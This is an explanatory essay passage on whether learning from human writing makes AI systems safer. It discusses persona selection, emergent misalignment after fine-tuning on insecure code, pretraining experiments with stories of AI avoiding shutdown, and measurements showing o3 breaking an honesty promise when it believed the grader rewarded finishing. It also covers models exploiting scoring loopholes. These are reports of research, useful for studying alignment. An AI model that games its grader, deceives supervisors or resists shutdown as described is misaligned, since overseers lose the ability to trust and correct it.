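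Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that pretraining on human text also supplies the concept of winning someone's approval. The rewards may not distinguish between the two concepts, so the disagreement is mostly about which one training uses. Experiments on training data can test this better than either analogy.

Even if a model did take on human aims, it could still be dangerous, because people are. Human writing includes guides to fraud and speeches in favour of massacres. Most people never do serious harm, partly because each has limited power, needs other people's help and could go to prison. Banks have somebody else check a cashier's till rather than relying on the cashier's upbringing alone. A system with ordinary human motives and few of these limits could do far more damage than an ordinary person.

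Human-like faults have the advantage of being familiar. Auditors know how to recognise and catch embezzlement, but nobody has rules against a stranger fault, such as secretly using a company's resources to count sand. Learning from people may help keep a system safe by making its misbehaviour easier to recognise, even if it doesn't make misbehaviour less likely.

Today's language models learn first from human text and then from trial and error, so they have more than one kind of origin. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks favours whatever behaviour passes the test, much as natural selection favoured squirrels that hid nuts because they were more likely to survive the winter. The larger this stage becomes, the less reassurance people can take from the finished system's origin in human text.

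### Exact copies and pooled learning

The material a system is made of affects its danger by changing its abilities rather than its goals. Hinton points out that digital computers keep the program separate from the hardware, so exactly the same model can run on many machines and outlast any of them. A low-power analogue machine could instead learn to use the quirks of its own circuits, as a brain does. Hinton calls such computation mortal, because the knowledge is lost when the hardware fails. Another machine could acquire that knowledge only by imitating the first, which is slow.

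Identical digital models can pool what they learn:

1. Each copy studies different data and works out how it would change each parameter.
2. The copies average their changes.
3. Every copy applies the average, so all of them benefit from data that most of them never saw.

If one copy would raise a parameter by 0.04 and another would lower it by 0.02, both raise it by the average, 0.01. In *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, an interview excerpt published by CEOInterviews, Hinton estimates that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits this way. At 1.3 bits per character, that equals the information in 1.7 million novels. Much of it is surely redundant, but no teacher can give a pupil nearly as much at once. Hinton thinks this sharing explains why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

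Pooling happens mainly in training, because the parameters of a released model normally stay fixed. Copying continues after release and creates its own dangers. If thieves take a model's file, its owners can't get it back in any useful sense, because deleting one copy leaves the others. Copies also share their faults, so a trick that fools one copy will probably fool all of them, whereas a trick that fools one human clerk may not fool others with different upbringings.

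But exact copying also helps with safety. Testers can put the same model through a million situations, including ones too dangerous to try on a person, and return it to its starting state each time. Their findings and repairs apply to every copy.

These effects come from being digital rather than from being made of silicon, since an analogue silicon chip could be as mortal as a brain. They are also compatible with the irrelevance argument, because an analogue machine and a digital one may think equally well and still differ in what they can do if only the digital one can be copied quickly.

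### Whether brain emulation would be safer

A brain emulation would be a human mind running on digital hardware. The case for its safety rests on what Bostrom calls inheritance, the idea that an emulation might keep the motives of the person it was copied from. If developers copied someone who had behaved decently for forty years, they would have far better evidence about the emulation's aims than anyone has about the aims of a new kind of neural network.

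Bostrom warns that copying a human brain, or later trying to make the emulation more intelligent, could easily corrupt its goals. Gaps in the scan are another difficulty. When researchers used a network based on a worm's wiring to drive a fly's body, they relied on training to make it walk. If developers also used training to fill the gaps in a human emulation, some of its motives might come from the training rather than the person.

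Even a perfect emulation would be in an unusual position. Bostrom and Yudkowsky calculate that if it ran a thousand times faster than a brain, it would experience one second as 17 minutes. Supervisors who went home for a weekend would leave it alone for more than five years of its time. The person's forty years of good behavior are not much evidence of how anyone would act in those conditions.

Copying could also change the aims of a whole population. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an emulation that wants as large a clan as possible. Its copies are adults from the start and share this wish, so they begin copying themselves at once. Suppose only one of 1,000 emulations wants a clan. If its clan doubles every day, it will have 1,024 members after ten days and outnumber all the others, unless it runs out of money for computers and electricity first. All these emulations have a human origin, but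 without limits on copying, natural selection would start again among them, much faster than it ever worked on people.

Emulation may still be safer than building a powerful mind by trial and error, especially if developers chose the person carefully and controlled how fast the emulation ran and how it was copied. But research towards emulation could be dangerous, because long before anyone can copy a whole person, neuroscientists may learn enough about brains to help engineers build more capable networks. Those networks would not be copies of anybody, so no one could use a person's life as evidence of their motives.

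## What training on human writing does to a system's behaviour

A language model learns from the writing of a great many people, though it is not a copy of any one of them. If a system's history is evidence about its aims, then training on human writing should show in the model's behaviour. Researchers can test this by changing the text a model learns from and checking whether its behaviour changes too.

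### A cast of characters

To predict how a story or a quarrel on a web forum continues, a model has to predict what the people in it will do. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example in which the pretrained network behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues a story about Linda, who wants a reference from her former colleague David and doesn't know that he is after the same job. In the network's continuation, David gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the network must keep track in some way of what Linda knows and what David wants.

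Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, call such a character a persona. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate a huge range of personas, including real people, characters from novels and the robots of science fiction. Later training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character whose lines a chatbot writes. If they are right, a developer who wants to predict a training example's effect should ask what sort of character would give that answer, because training on it makes the Assistant more like that character.

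Some of what chatbots write seems to be inherited from human writing. When someone asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our biology". Another Claude model, which was running a vending machine, promised to deliver a customer's order itself, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. It is hard to think of a reward that would teach a model to say it wears clothes. Anthropic writes in its *persona selection model* that it "wouldn't know how to train an AI assistant that's not human-like".

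Such remarks are weak evidence of a persona, though. People who write about evolution often write "our ancestors", and a model could repeat the phrase without simulating anyone. An experiment by Lukas Berglund and colleagues provides stronger evidence, because it indicates that a model can turn a description of a character into behaviour. They trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they then told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although its training had included no examples of this.

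### Insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer simple programming requests with code that contained security holes. Some of the models' answers to unrelated questions then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers and users would reject. *Nature* published a version of the study in January 2026.

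Marks and colleagues explain the result as a change of character. A programmer who puts security holes in other people's code is probably careless or malicious, and malicious people do other bad things too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model starts out treating the Assistant as 90 per cent likely to be careful, 9 per cent likely to be careless and 1 per cent likely to be malicious. A careful programmer would write a given piece of insecure code 1 per cent of the time, a careless one 20 per cent and a malicious one 80 per cent. To update on an example, we multiply each character's probability by its chance of writing the code, then rescale so that the total is 100 per cent:

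| Insecure examples so far | Careful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 26% | 51% | 23% |
| 2 | 1% | 36% | 63% |
| 3 | under 0.1% | 12% | 88% |

Real training is much more gradual, and Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to treat all later training as updating of this kind. But experiments have confirmed a prediction of this account. A careful programmer would also write insecure code if the user asked for it, perhaps for a lesson on security, so the code is then no longer evidence of malice. Models trained on the same code with such a request attached did not become broadly misaligned.

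Miles Wang and colleagues looked for the malicious character inside GPT-4o and found a pattern of activity, which they called a "toxic persona", that was stronger in misaligned versions of the model. When they turned the pattern up or down, misaligned behaviour became more or less common. The same pattern appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. This is the best evidence that the bad behaviour draws on human writing, because it links a pattern that helps to cause the behaviour to particular kinds of passage. Marks and colleagues add that patterns which later training creates from scratch may be harder to interpret, in which case studies like this one would mostly find patterns inherited from pretraining.

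Developers had already trained GPT-4o to prefer approved answers to disapproved ones, so another possible explanation is that training on insecure code pushes a model towards disapproved answers of every kind. Those answers would then resemble villains' lines, but the tendency to give them would not have come from those lines.

Rewarding a model for bad behaviour does not always make it broadly malicious. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes models that developers first trained to have a particular character and then rewarded for misbehaving, in one case by exploiting flaws in how their tasks were scored. The models took harmful actions more often in a test of agents, but extreme emergent misalignment stayed near zero. By contrast, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that training on open cheating increased misaligned behaviour elsewhere. The effect probably depends on the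 model and on exactly what the training rewards.

### Stories about AI in the training text

All these experiments changed models that had already been pretrained. To find out what the pretraining text contributes, researchers have to train models from scratch, which is expensive. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) did this with four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each trained on 550 billion tokens, and varied only the text about AI.

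One version learned from ordinary web text. For another, the team removed about 9 per cent of that text by filtering out documents about AI and about sinister non-human minds, such as the computer HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The other two versions received the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of invented documents, including news stories, research papers and science fiction. The AI systems in one version's invented documents gave in to temptations such as avoiding a shutdown, while those in the other's resisted them.

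The team then set 4,174 questions that each described a situation and offered an AI assistant two actions. One action was misaligned and would help the AI protect itself, gain power or get its own way. The team based 2,671 of the questions on articles about AI safety, and the invented documents covered similar situations. The other 1,503 came from textbook material, and the team wrote no documents for them.

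| What the model learned about AI | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Only the comparison between ordinary and filtered web text tests the effect of human writing, because language models wrote the invented documents. Removing most of what people say about AI cut misaligned choices by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. Ordinary discussion of AI, which includes stories about robot uprisings and research papers about AI's dangers, therefore seems to make misaligned choices more common. But the filter also removed a lot of harmless material about AI, so we can't tell which documents mattered. The team didn't repeat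 the runs to see how much the results vary by chance, because each version took about 20,000 hours of processor time to train.

The stories of good behaviour had a much larger effect, which also extended to the textbook questions, so the model had not simply memorised the right answers. It may still have learned a rule for this kind of quiz, such as choosing the option in which the AI obeys its developers. Two-choice questions can't distinguish a model that would behave well from one that has learned how AI systems in its training text usually choose. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too weak for a test that requires a model to act.

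The effect of the good examples lasted through fine-tuning. The team gave all four versions the same further training on conversations and preferred answers, and then told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The version with good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the version trained on ordinary text. The version with bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, although it should have done worse if models simply become whatever their training text describes. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing many bad examples early on may make bad behaviour easier to train away later.

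Good examples also failed to protect models against emergent misalignment, and the team did not test reinforcement learning.

### What Anthropic tells Claude about its origin

Based on the persona hypothesis, Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training text, which Anthropic has already tried. They see a similar purpose in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the document that sets out Claude's intended character, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith. It tells Claude that it is a new kind of entity and need not resemble the AI of fiction. It also says that Claude doesn't have to regard itself as an outsider or see humans and AIs as opposing camps, because people made it and the record of human civilisation shaped it deeply. Anthropic hopes the document will help AI systems to "embody the best in humanity".

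Claude did learn from human writing, so the account of its origin is true. But if Claude behaves like a member of human civilisation, human writing may not be the cause, because Anthropic also uses the constitution to shape it. Marks and colleagues describe the constitution as partly an attempt to create a new archetype, which later training can draw out. Claude might behave like a member of human civilisation because it has learned that it is one, much as Berglund's model wrote in German after learning that the chatbot Pangolin does.

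Human stories offer few examples of some traits, such as comfort with being switched off, with lacking lasting memory or with working with many copies of oneself. A developer who wants a system to have these traits can't rely on finding a suitable character in human writing and has to write one.

### Siding with the grader

Reinforcement learning can give a model tendencies that nobody wrote into the training text. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with loopholes in their rules or scoring. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to, as Composer 2.5 did with its leftover cache file. Reward-seeking would be a more general tendency, in which a model works out what the grader (the process that scores its attempts) will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model acts the same way as a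 well-behaved one.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader:

1. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as style guides and news articles, about a world in which the grader prefers one thing and users or OpenAI's leaders prefer the opposite.
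2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

The measure is the difference between two rates:

gap = R(grader wants it, the others don't) − R(the others want it, grader doesn't)

R is how often the model shows the behaviour being measured. The gap is positive if the model follows the grader, negative if it follows the other party and zero if it ignores both. The documents described only what people and graders prefer, never how AI systems respond, so a model could not produce a gap by copying a character in them. The swap matters because a model that learned only that the grader likes double quotation marks might infer that users like them too and use them for that reason.

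The researchers applied this to saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a long reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later copies sided more with the grader on matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents instead set users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law against each other, the results changed comparatively little during the run. That makes it less likely that the later copies were just better at absorbing documents of any kind.

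Another test was about honesty. The model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

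Training on the documents showed that the late copy's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. The training didn't make the copy dishonest, because it had broken the promise about 87 per cent of the time beforehand. In another experiment, on the open model gpt-oss-120b, explicit training to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

Højmark and colleagues studied unfinished copies of o3, mostly in coding tasks, and the released model may behave differently. They also can't exclude an unnoticed difference between the documents about graders and those about people. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) looked for the effect in Olmo 3, whose developers published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Both results could be right, since Olmo probably had much less of this training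 than o3, but the evidence for the effect so far comes from one company's models.

Reinforcement learning can also spread good behaviour beyond the situations used in training. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI report that rewarding traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations from health, science and education also improved behaviour in other fields and in response to hostile prompts.

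### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a framework meant to explain which traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers have tested it on several models and training methods. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

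Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model can score well on an exercise either through a trick that works only there or through the general habit of working out what the grader checks. At first the trick is 1,000 times as common as the habit. Each round of training makes whatever works in that exercise 1 per cent more common. After 1,000 rounds on one exercise, both have grown equally, so the trick is still 1,000 times as common. If the developers instead spread the 1,000 rounds evenly over 100 exercises, each exercise's trick grows for only ten rounds, while the habit grows for all 1,000 and ends up about 19 times as common as any one trick.

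*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more careful toy model. Even if reasoning about reward is very rare at the start, enough variety in training can make it dominant.

But doing what the developers intended is also a general habit, like seeking reward, and it works every time in well-designed exercises. Varied exercises favour both habits over narrow tricks, but don't favour one over the other. Developers can't easily fix this by adding more exercises of the same quality, because a reward-seeking model would do just as well on them. The balance between the two habits may depend on how often the exercises reward something the developers didn't intend, and on which habit was more common when reinforcement learning began.

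*Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics*, from Geodesic, the group that ran the experiments on AI stories, argues that the tendencies a model has at the start of heavy reinforcement learning can shape the outcome, partly through "rich-get-richer" dynamics. The more often a model already shows a habit, the more chances that habit has to earn a reward. So more reinforcement learning could strengthen a character the model picked up from human writing in pretraining, instead of erasing it.

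### How far human writing predicts behaviour

A model trained on human writing will probably be able to act like many kinds of people and fictional machines, and when it misbehaves, the misbehaviour will often look familiar. But knowing that it learned from human writing is little help in predicting which of these characters it will act like. Tice and colleagues trained four models on mostly the same web text, yet before fine-tuning, the rate at which the models chose the misaligned action ranged from 9 to 51 per cent. Adding about 1 per cent more text made a larger difference than removing nearly everything people had written about AI. Predicting a model's behaviour therefore also requires knowing what its developers added and rewarded.

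There is some evidence against even the claim that later training only selects a character. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a message in which the user tosses a coin to decide which task to give the Assistant. Heads means a sum about dice, and tails means a plan to poison a city's water. The model wrote that the coin landed "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Before later training, the network usually gave each side about the same chance over many versions of this test. If the model's preferences belonged only to the Assistant, they should not affect how the user's coin lands. Perhaps the network has acquired preferences that don't belong to any character, or it now writes stories in which things go well for the Assistant.

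Reward-seeking may come from human writing, even though it doesn't appear to. Human writing describes many people who learn what the examiner wants instead of learning the subject, and reinforcement learning might make the Assistant more like them. On this reading, training made o3 more like a particular kind of person, not less human-like. One test would be whether other habits of such people, such as flattering a boss, increase along with reward-seeking.

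*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* gives a reason to doubt that selection among characters can explain everything. Under enough pressure from reinforcement learning, the reasoning that models write out can become harder for people to read. We wouldn't expect this if training only made a model more like one person and less like another. AlphaGo Zero learned to pursue a win at Go with no characters to choose from, so reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without human examples.

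Marks and colleagues expect much more reinforcement learning to give models more opportunity to develop aims outside any persona. They had not noticed the hypothesis becoming less useful in 2025, when this kind of training grew a great deal, but that is an informal impression. They think the kind of task may matter too. A model that answers customers' letters can do well by acting like a helpful person, whereas one that runs hundreds of factories from sensor readings has no human character to imitate. Predictions based on human writing are therefore likely to become less reliable as reinforcement learning grows, sooner in work that no person has ever done than in conversation.
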